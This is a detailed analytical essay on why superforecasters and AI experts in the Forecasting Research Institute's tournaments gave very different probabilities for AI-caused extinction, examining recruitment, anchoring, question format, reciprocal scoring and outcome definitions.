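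Whether the superforecasters ranked AI or nuclear weapons as the greater danger depends on the threshold and the date. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then. They thought nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but a third as likely to do so by 2050. They ranked nuclear weapons above AI for catastrophe at every date, so reports that superforecasters rank AI above nuclear war are correct only for extinction from 2050 onwards.

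Both groups gave asteroids, solar flares and other natural events about a 0.004% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Before the tournament, Karger had thought the experts might give higher probabilities for everything because they were less well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched real frequencies less closely. He took the agreement on natural events, for which geology and astronomy provide a record going back millions of years, as evidence against that idea. The forecasts for natural pathogens are also evidence against it, since the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe was slightly higher than the experts'.

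But some participants do seem to worry more in general. FRI found that those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. The groups probably differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, and that difference can affect their forecasts only where the historical record leaves room for disagreement. This difference can't easily explain the whole AI gap, because the experts on nuclear weapons also worried more than the superforecasters, yet their estimate at the 10% threshold was only twice as high.

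### Disagreement within each group

The two groups' medians are much closer together than the individual forecasts within each group. In the individual answers FRI published, the middle 90% of all participants' forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 run from about one in a million to about 37%, a factor of roughly 400,000. That range excludes seven people who answered exactly zero. For nuclear extinction, the same range runs from about 0.0007% to 4%, a factor of about 5,600. Across both groups, participants therefore disagreed far more about AI than about nuclear weapons.

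The superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 were more scattered than the experts'. Their highest was about 100 billion times their lowest one above zero. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' forecasts were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1% to near certainty, so the least worried experts were well below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The experts' forecasts for 2030 were also widely spread, over about ten powers of ten.

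Knowing only that a participant was an AI expert therefore doesn't help much in predicting their forecast. The 3% risk of extinction attributed to AI experts was the median of 29 forecasts, not a figure they agreed on, and some of those forecasts differed from it by a factor of 30. In both groups, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to give lower probabilities themselves.

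FRI's confidence intervals measure only how precisely a sample locates the median, which depends on the sample's size. A reader of FRI's announcement found the 95% intervals for extinction from any cause surprisingly narrow. The upper end was only twice the lower end for the superforecasters, and five times the lower end for the experts on existential risk in general. Another reader replied that the intervals are for the group's median forecast. They can be narrow even when individual forecasts differ by a factor of millions, because extreme answers hardly move a median.

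The XPT medians depend on who answered. Hadshar gives the median tournament forecasts for the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also filled in the closing survey. For AI extinction by 2100, these are 0.225% and 2%, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. The gap shrinks from 2.6 percentage points to 1.8, but the ratio rises slightly, from 7.9 to 8.9. Leaving out ten of the 88 superforecasters lowered their median by two-fifths, so the second digit of any of these figures means very little.

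## Could the choice of participants, the question format or the scoring have produced the gap?

Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, in the same format and under the same payment rules. If the format had made every answer ten times too high, the experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 would still be about eight times the superforecasters'. A flaw in the procedure could produce that gap only by changing the two groups' answers by different factors. Recruitment is the most likely source of such a flaw, because FRI recruited the two groups in different ways.

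### Who took part

FRI recruited experts by contacting organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described the project as being about "potential predictors of existential risk". People who thought the subject was silly had little reason to sign up or to spend several hours a week taking part.

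About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

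The experts also dropped out at a higher rate than the superforecasters, 51% compared with 19%. One participant who withdrew early, and who claimed no expertise, described the tedium of rewording the same scepticism for dozens of slightly different questions. If sceptical experts left for that reason, which nobody has shown, the experts who stayed would be more worried than the group FRI recruited.

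A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the meetup-goers could matter. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave forecasts for extinction by 2100 that run fairly evenly, on a scale of powers of ten, from 0.1% to near certainty. Suppose that 42% of the 29, or 12 people, had been to a meetup, and that these were the 12 most worried. The other 17 would then have a median of around 0.5%, hardly above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Nobody should expect the sorting to be that perfect. If eight of the 12 came from the upper half of the ranking and four from the lower half, the median of the rest would be a little over 1%. (The 42% is for experts of all kinds, so the share among AI experts may differ.)

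Selection could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that the meetup-goers were wrong. They may have become worried about AI by going to meetups, or they may have studied AI, become worried and then started going. In the second case, leaving them out would remove some of the best-informed people in the sample.

AI researchers recruited outside existential-risk circles also gave fairly high figures. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines reach human-level intelligence. That question is looser than the XPT's, and only 17% of the people contacted replied, so the survey has its own selection problem. Still, it makes it less plausible that the experts' 3% came only from members of the existential-risk movement.

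### The earlier estimates in the question documents

Before answering, participants could read background documents that included earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One reader of FRI's report listed the seven estimates as 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. People tend to give answers close to a number they have just seen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The experts' median of 3% is not far from 5%, which appears four times in the list.

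The figures don't all refer to the same event. The 1 in 10 is Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, which humanity could survive. The documents also cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity. Many of the futures these estimates cover would leave far more than 5,000 people alive, so anyone who started from either figure to forecast the chance of fewer than 5,000 survivors should have lowered it. Otherwise, their forecast would still include those futures.

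Both groups had the same documents, so anchoring would have pulled the superforecasters up towards 5% too, but their median ended up 13 times lower. Anchoring could have produced the gap only if it affected the experts much more strongly. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity about a related bias, thought it would probably affect experts less than the public, because most of the experts had formed their views before the tournament.

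The list may even have lowered the experts' forecasts. One participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the upper limit of respectable opinion and hadn't wanted to exceed it. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain the gap at earlier dates. Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, so it gave nobody a number to copy for 2030, where the ratio between the two groups is largest.

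Carlsmith's method may also have influenced the forecasts. He broke the catastrophe into a chain of six conditions and multiplied their probabilities. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied this approach with their own numbers, and suggested that it tends to produce answers of around 5% because people who can't picture a step clearly put it somewhere near 50%. Six steps at 60% each do give 4.7%, but six steps at 40% give 0.41%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. A seemingly mild disagreement of 20 percentage points on each step can therefore make the final forecasts differ by a factor of 11.

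### Percentages and odds

Some of the evidence on question format comes from the public. When FRI asked 912 college graduates to give probabilities as percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). FRI then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million.

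FRI changed both the answer format and the examples people saw first, so the survey can't show which change caused the drop. Readers of the report disagreed about the cause. One would expect the drop even with few examples, arguing that people associate percentages with elections and odds with lotteries. Another thought that a list of very unlikely events mattered more. A survey with four versions, combining percentages or odds with common or rare examples, would separate the two effects.

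Neither set of answers looks like a settled belief. An extinction risk of 1 in 15 million is lower than the chance that a random newborn becomes president, and 600 times lower than the 0.004% that both XPT groups gave for extinction from natural events such as asteroids alone. The 5% from the percentage format, by contrast, is higher than the superforecasters' figure and close to the experts'. AI's share of the total risk changed much less between formats, from 40% in the percentage answers to 50% in the odds answers, so people seem to have had some idea of how the dangers compare and almost none of their absolute size.

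FRI didn't run the odds version on the XPT's participants, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them. The FRI employee expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, and among experts, who had thought about the subject before. A reader replied that an effect smaller than a factor of several hundred thousand could still be huge.

Subject knowledge alone doesn't stop the question format from affecting people's answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI experts about future milestones in two ways. Some experts gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, such as 50%. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years, such as 25. Both formats should produce points on the same probability curve, but the answers differed on every prediction question, and the researchers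 averaged them.

Practice with probabilities probably helps. Using percentages, the superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, so the format didn't stop them from writing very small numbers. It may have hindered the experts more. If an odds format had cut the experts' 3% by a factor of eight and left the superforecasters' 0.38% unchanged, the gap would have disappeared, but nobody has tested whether it would have that effect. The organisers had anticipated the difficulty, and in their 2022 paper Karger and colleagues recommended that participants in such tournaments practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

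### Paying people to predict one another

Because nobody can score forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. In the basic version, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed for questions of this kind, it works as follows:

1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't see each other's answers.
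2. Each forecaster submits a number.
3. The organisers find the median of each team.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close their number is to the other team's median, using the squared distance.

Suppose the five members of the other team answer 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 20%, so their median is 1%. Sofia submitted 2%, which is a squared distance of 1 from the median, and Tomas submitted 5%, which is a squared distance of 16. Sofia earns more, and both learn this within days instead of in 2100.

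The idea resembles a newspaper contest imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. People may agree on something other than the truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win only if they all give the same number. They win if they all write zero without thinking, just as they would if they all did serious modelling and wrote 500 million.

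The method avoids this trap if the forecasters know that at least one of them always works out a careful answer. The others then have to do the same, because guessing zero would lose them the prize. But this holds only if everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer, and careful people in the XPT worked for months and reached answers on AI that differed by a factor of eight.

The 2021 paper's model also shows how the method could pull forecasts together. Leaving aside the cost of effort, a forecaster who reports f loses α(f − t)² + π(f − m)². Here t is the forecaster's own best estimate and m is the number the others are likely to give. The weights α and π show how much the forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. The loss is smallest at

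f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

If Tomas believes 5%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize, he reports 3%. If the prize matters three times as much to him as the truth, he reports 2%. In the model, forecasters report what they believe because they have no reason to expect the others to think differently. In a dispute between two camps, forecasters' beliefs differ from what they expect the others to say.

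The XPT avoided much of this problem by asking for more numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Tomas could write 5% for himself and 1% for the superforecasters without compromising on either. The drawback is that his own 5% no longer directly earned or lost him anything, so FRI had to rely on his sincerity. If participants still felt some pull towards the other group's forecasts, it would have made the gap look smaller than it was, so this part of the scoring can't have created the gap.

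Researchers can use events with known outcomes to test whether predicting other people's forecasts leads to accurate forecasts. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. They promised $100 prizes to the most accurate people in one group, and to the people whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters in another. In a third group, they awarded the prizes by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of predictions, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting events.

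This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the questions were about the next few weeks, and participants had to predict the forecasts of one panel with a strong record, not those of two groups that disagreed. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events at the end of the century.

### The best predictors gave lower risks

FRI ranked participants by how well they had predicted other people's forecasts, and the most accurate were much less worried. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the figures for extinction from any cause by 2100.

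| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth at predicting others | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Worst fifth at predicting others | 7% | 32% | 4.6 |

Among the best predictors, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts is less than half the ratio for all participants, and the gap falls from five percentage points to 0.7. The pattern also holds for AI. The best fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best fifth of experts often gave forecasts of AI risk that were about a tenth of the full expert group's.

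One explanation, which *The Returns to Science* calls plausible, is that these people understood everybody's arguments best and concluded that the risk was low. If this explanation is right, much of the experts' worry comes from people who hadn't understood their opponents' arguments.

However, low forecasters could also have scored well without understanding what others believed. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose one participant puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.5% and another at 25%, and both predict that everyone agrees with them. The true medians are 0.38% and 3%. The low forecaster misses them by about 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and the high forecaster misses both by more than 20. This fits the finding by Karger and colleagues that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were.

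Skill at predicting opinions matters only if it is linked to skill at predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that it is for short-range questions. If skill at predicting opinions were a sign of good judgment, and good judgment led to low estimates of risk, participants who did well on short-range questions should have given lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions that had resolved by 2025 and did not find this pattern. The best fifth of the experts is also only about 16 people from five fields, which is too few to say much about AI in particular.

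### Zeros and careless answers

Seven of the 163 participants who estimated the probability of AI extinction by 2100 answered exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* treats these answers as unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low".

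A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, because the answers are multiplied together, but zeros have little effect on a median. Leaving out six zeros would move the superforecasters' median up by three places in a ranking of 88. That could change the second digit of 0.38%, and perhaps the first, but it wouldn't bring the median near 3%.

One participant remembered people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, and someone who put the number of humans still to be born below 100. Another reported that only about a third of their team took part in the discussions, and that one member thought humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided it. The participant who reported this believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster, and didn't think they deserved the title. Others had better experiences, and one said the best discussions came in the later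 stages.

These are the recollections of a few volunteers who cared enough to write online. Careless answers also tend to err in both directions, which has little effect on a median. They could still matter if FRI had let many ordinary forecasters into the superforecaster group. But the public's median for AI extinction was 2%, so people who resembled the public would probably have raised the superforecasters' median and narrowed the gap.

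The participants' accounts are more useful for explaining why so few people changed their minds. One superforecaster thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly and that the discussions offered little after the first two weeks of almost three months. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and had forgotten the details by the time comments arrived a week or more later. Teams had a dozen or so members, most with anonymous usernames, and several people would have preferred smaller groups or live calls. By the time the superforecasters met the experts, many were tired, and FRI no longer required them to post.

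Participants on both sides also thought the other side was poorly informed. The superforecaster who complained about the 59 questions was worried about AI and found that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as the same hype that had disappointed people before. A participant from the other camp thought most of the worried people had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

The gap existed before the debate began, so poor debate can explain only why it persisted. Karger also doubts that more effort would have closed it. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said that participants in FRI's next study of AI risk spent some 50 to 100 hours each, understood one another's arguments, and still hardly converged. He said critics could always ask for more hours, but he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

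### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal (2024), which organises open evaluations of research outside the journals, also evaluated FRI's working paper. It published reports by two anonymous evaluators and a summary that David Reinstein and Anca Hanea wrote with them. According to *Deep Analysis*, a comparison that an AI model produced at The Unjournal's request, the evaluation covered how FRI framed the questions and chose its experts, and included a suggestion to share the data.

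According to the same comparison, some changes in the 2025 journal article might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the article doesn't include several larger changes they suggested, including more statistical inference. The Unjournal warned that the evaluators or the AI model might be mistaken and invited FRI's researchers to respond, so the comparison is weak evidence about what the article lacks.

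If the 29 experts were a random sample of a larger population, the usual 95% interval for that population's median would run from about the 9th lowest answer to the 21st. Given how evenly their answers were spread, that is roughly 0.5% to 12%. The lower end is just above the superforecasters' 0.38%. Chance in who was sampled is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole gap, though it could have made the ratio much larger or smaller than eight.

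### How much of the gap could remain

FRI used the same recruiting channels, answer format and payment rules for all the experts in the XPT, so if the procedure made experts look more worried than superforecasters in general, it should have done so for nuclear weapons as well as AI. The experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 times the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and 5.6 times for AI. Even if the procedure produced the entire nuclear gap, which is unlikely, the same effect would leave a factor of 2.8 unexplained for AI. This comparison doesn't help for extinction, where the ratios were 7.4 for nuclear weapons and 7.9 for AI. A general tendency to inflate experts' small probabilities could in principle account for nearly all of both gaps.

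The check also can't detect a bias that applies only to AI. Recruiting through effective altruism could introduce one if its members worry more about AI than about nuclear war. In the more moderate of the two cases above, removing the meetup-goers lowers the experts' extinction median from 3% to a little over 1%, which would still be about three times the superforecasters' median. Correcting for anchoring and the answer format could narrow the gap further, but only if these affected the experts much more than the superforecasters, and nobody has measured whether they did. A reasonable guess is that measurement and recruitment together account for a factor of two or three of the gap in extinction forecasts. The remaining difference, roughly threefold, would then come from what the two groups believed or how they understood the question.

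## Did the gap shrink when the same people were asked about other outcomes?

In April and May 2023, FRI asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to forecast several AI outcomes. The worried group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For a set of six bad outcomes over the next thousand years, it was only 1.3 times as high. But in percentage points, the gap first grew from 20 to 31, and it fell to 10 only when the question covered the full thousand years.

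### How the study worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together under agreed rules to find out why. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning and manners. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, and then through a wider search. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* (2023) puts the grant at $150,000.

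FRI wanted concerned participants who put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%, but three of them started at 10%, 9% and 4%. Two of the sceptics started at 1.5% and 3%. Even so, the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap at the beginning or at the end.

The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, on why this century might be the most important in history. All participants argued on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so Karger's recollection of 50 to 100 hours each fits the sceptics better.

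The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study, which Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 report's subtitle referred to "potential and pitfalls".

### What counted as an existential catastrophe

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The answer would be yes if at least one of these things happened:

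- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there without a break for at least a million years, starting before 2100.
- The human population falls below 1 million and stays there without a break for at least a million years, starting before 2100.

FRI called the second and third conditions "unrecoverable collapse". Nobody could confirm either until about the year 1,002,000, so a forecaster has to judge whether a collapse in, say, 2090 would be permanent.

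This definition and the XPT's extinction threshold each cover outcomes that the other excludes. If a plague left 4,000 people in 2080 and their descendants rebuilt civilisation, it would have counted as an extinction in the XPT but not as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study. If 600,000 people survived and their numbers never recovered, only the 2023 study's definition would be met.

The output condition is more severe than it sounds. One sceptic calculated that $1 trillion is more than 99% below the present level, and concluded that at least 85% of people would have to be dead for output to fall that far. The remaining 1.2 billion would live on about $830 a year each.

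FRI also changed the rule about causes, so that AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. Half the panel would come from the staff working on global health and well-being, and half from those working on long-run risks to humanity. Unlike the XPT's, the rule has no one-year limit, so an AI system that weakened governments for a decade before a final war could count. FRI kept the XPT's definition of a human, but added that it wouldn't be a catastrophe if everyone chose to become a digital being.

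### The forecasts before and after the debate

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians therefore fell from 250 to about 167, and the gap from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points.

The whole fall in the median of the 11-person concerned group came from one participant, who went from 25% to 20% because people had taken AI risk more seriously that spring than the participant had expected. In all, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

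Two of these revisions had to do with the definition. One sceptic had started at 0.1%, thinking mostly about the words "million years". They then noticed that a disaster before 2100 could count even if the last people didn't die until 2120 or 2220. That, together with the warnings of people who had helped to build AI, took the forecast to 0.3%. When the same sceptic worked out how many deaths the output condition implied, the forecast came down to 0.2%. (They also gave a second reason, to do with military AI.)

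The most worried participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over and humans survive, at least for a while. They ended up putting about 10% on a takeover without extinction. The definition of existential catastrophe excluded some of the futures they feared, so that part of the drop doesn't show that they had become more hopeful.

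As in the XPT, careful people could misread the definition, but misreadings probably had little effect on the gap. If all the sceptics had answered three times too low, correcting their answers would raise their median from 0.12% to 0.36%. The ratio between the two groups' medians would drop from 167 to 56, but the gap would shrink by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Widening the outcome

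The study also included three questions with looser definitions of disaster or a longer horizon. The first was about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The other two come from a survey that one participant had suggested, and cover a set of six bad outcomes. The table gives the medians, with the closing forecasts for existential catastrophe in the first row.

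| Outcome | Deadline | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the same six outcomes | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts falls at every step. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that disagreement decreased when the questions covered more kinds of harm and a longer period. The part about kinds of harm is wrong if disagreement is measured in percentage points. That gap was wider for the six outcomes by 2100 than for existential catastrophe by 2100, and wider still for the deaths of 60% of humanity. As with the XPT's two thresholds, the ratio can fall while the gap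 grows because the sceptics' figures start so close to zero.

Each step raises both groups' forecasts. Going from existential catastrophe to the deaths of 60% of humanity adds 12 points for the concerned group and less than one for the sceptics, so the gap in points widens. So the concerned group thought there was a substantial chance that AI would kill most people without causing a permanent collapse. Going from there to the six outcomes adds three points for the concerned group and 6.6 for the sceptics, and the gap begins to narrow.

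Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the 60% question that the disagreement goes deeper than whether a few people would survive an AI disaster. The forecasts support this conclusion. A disaster that kills 60% of today's population leaves 3.2 billion people alive, so forecasters didn't have to judge whether people in submarines or uncontacted tribes would survive, and the groups were still 31 points apart. Their medians differed by a factor of 32 on this question and 167 on existential catastrophe, so on a logarithmic scale the first gap accounts for about two-thirds of the second. The other third comes from what the groups thought would follow such a disaster. Dividing the medians implies that the sceptics gave it a 12% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, and the concerned group 62%.

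One sceptic wrote that the gap on this question shouldn't matter to governments, because a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance are both much too high and require the same response.

### The six bad outcomes

The survey divided the possible futures up to 2100 into 11 kinds, only one of which could come true. Most involve "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. More than 60% of a panel of US economists would have to agree that it existed. The table lists the six bad outcomes first.

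| By 2100 | In the bad set? | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction on purpose | Yes | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | Yes | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | Yes | 0.01% | 3% |
| Powerful AI, or people using it, cuts the population below half its 2023 level without extinction | Yes | 1% | 5% |
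| Well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | Yes | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI without human direction | Yes | 2.5% | 1% |
| Well-being between 4 and 8 | No | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being above 8 | No | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | No | 20.4% | 4% |
| No powerful AI | No | 10% | 12% |
| Something else | No | 1% | 4% |

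The groups disagree most about AI intentionally causing extinction. Their medians differ by a factor of 800, using the sceptics' unrounded median of 0.015%. The factor is 300 for extinction by accident and about 18 for extinction through human misuse. On every other item, it is about five or less.

The sceptics' figure was higher than the concerned group's for both items about low well-being. For the misuse item, which included a worldwide surveillance state as an example, the sceptics' figure was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%. More than three-quarters of the concerned group gave a figure below the sceptics' median.

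FRI measured well-being with the World Happiness Report's method, in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and used the median country's score. For 2020 to 2022 that was Bolivia's 5.684. Half the world's countries, whatever their populations, would have to score below 4 to meet the definition. A tyranny confined to China and India would hardly change the median, although more than a third of humanity would live under it.

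The concerned group gave lower figures for misery than the sceptics partly, but not only, because they had put so much of their 100% on extinction. A difference remains among the futures in which people widely use powerful AI and the population stays above half its present level. The concerned group's medians for these futures add up to 51%, and the two miserable outcomes account for 3 of those points, or 6% of the total. The sceptics' medians add up to 45.5%, and the miserable outcomes account for 6.5 points, or 14%.

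If AI doesn't kill most people, the concerned group expects life with it to be very good. In these futures, they put a 75% probability on well-being above 8, which is higher than any country's score in 2023. The sceptics give that a 30% probability and put most of the rest on lives about as good as today's.

The two groups' totals for the six bad outcomes therefore reflect very different fears. The sceptics' medians add up to 7.6%, the same figure they gave when FRI asked about the whole set at once. Low well-being makes up 86% of that sum, and the three kinds of extinction make up less than 1%. In the concerned group, extinction makes up two-thirds of the sum and low well-being about an eighth. The ratio falls from 167 to 4.6 because FRI added outcomes that the sceptics find more likely than the concerned group does, not because the sceptics became more worried about extinction.

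### A thousand years

For the longer horizon, FRI asked how likely one of the six outcomes was in each of three periods, and how likely it was that none would happen in the next thousand years.

| One of the six outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Sum of the three periods | 39.6% | 39% |
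| Never in the thousand years | 70% | 60% |

FRI gets the 30% and 40% it reports by subtracting each figure in the last row from 100%. Adding up the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group, close to FRI's 40%, and 39.6% for the sceptics, almost ten points above FRI's 30%. Since medians needn't add up, the two groups may have differed by ten points over the thousand years or not at all.

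The two groups also agree less than their medians suggest. The median sceptic put the chance of avoiding all six outcomes at 70%, higher than three-quarters of the concerned group did.

The two groups' totals are nearly equal because two large disagreements cancel out. The concerned group's estimate of the risk is 27 points higher than the sceptics' before 2100 and 28 points lower after it. Averaged over the years in each period, the concerned group's estimate is about 0.45 points a year until 2100, 0.03 in the next century and 0.001 after that. They seem to think that if humanity reaches 2100 without a disaster, it has probably solved the problem. The sceptics' estimate is 0.1 points a year until 2100, 0.12 in the next century and 0.024 after that.

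Another question in the survey shows the same difference in timing. FRI asked when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Yet the two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%, so they differed mainly about what would follow its invention. Some participants didn't regard AI replacing humans in this way as a bad outcome, and FRI left it out of the six outcomes.

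In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger took the thousand-year answers to mean that both groups are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the danger will come. Rodriguez thought this mattered because it would give both sides reason to prepare in much the same way. Karger's interpretation fits the dates, but it is less certain that the two groups have the same danger in mind.

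### Separating the outcome from the date

The kind of outcome and the deadline both change between the forecasts of 0.12% and 20% and the forecasts of 30% and 40%. The survey lets us change the outcome and the deadline one at a time, but only in one order.

| | By 2100 | By 3023 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 0.12% and 20% | FRI didn't ask |
| Any of the six outcomes | 7.6% and 35% | 30% and 40% |

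Widening the outcome while keeping 2100 as the deadline cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 but increases the gap by 7.5 percentage points. Extending the deadline while keeping the six outcomes cuts the ratio from 4.6 to 1.3 and reduces the gap by 17 points. The wider outcome accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the ratio on a logarithmic scale, but only the longer deadline narrows the gap in points. The disagreement therefore appears to be mostly about what counts as a disaster if it is measured by ratios, and about time if it is measured in points.

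Karger's reading depends on which of the six outcomes people expected after 2100, which FRI didn't ask. If the mixture stayed the same as before 2100, extinction would make up 0.7% of the sceptics' 30%, or about 0.2%, and two-thirds of the concerned group's 40%, or about 26%. The groups would still differ about 125-fold on extinction over a thousand years, and their apparent agreement would come almost entirely from the sceptics' worry about misery. If everything the sceptics expected after 2100 was extinction, their figure would be about 22%, close to the concerned group's, and the two groups would be disagreeing about when extinction would happen.

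The truth is probably between the two cases. One sceptic told an opponent that their own view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, which fits the second case, but this was only one of the 11 sceptics. One extra question, on existential catastrophe by 3023, would have filled the empty cell.

### How much weight the figures can bear

FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger said in the same interview that the new study had accentuated the disagreement. Comparing the gaps across questions is more useful than looking at any single gap, because the same people answered every question.

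Even that comparison is biased. FRI chose the sceptics for their low answers on AI extinction, and people picked for an extreme answer to one question tend to give less extreme answers to others. The ratio would therefore have fallen somewhat whatever the other questions were about. It is hard to say by how much, but a fall from 167 to 4.6 is too large for this effect to be the main reason.

The groups are also small enough for chance to matter. If each were a random sample from a larger camp, the range from its third-lowest answer to its third-highest would contain the camp's true median about 93% of the time. For existential catastrophe, that range is 0.02% to 1% for the sceptics and 10% to 30% for the concerned group, so the concerned camp's median could be anywhere from 10 to 1,500 times the sceptics'. FRI didn't draw random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger.

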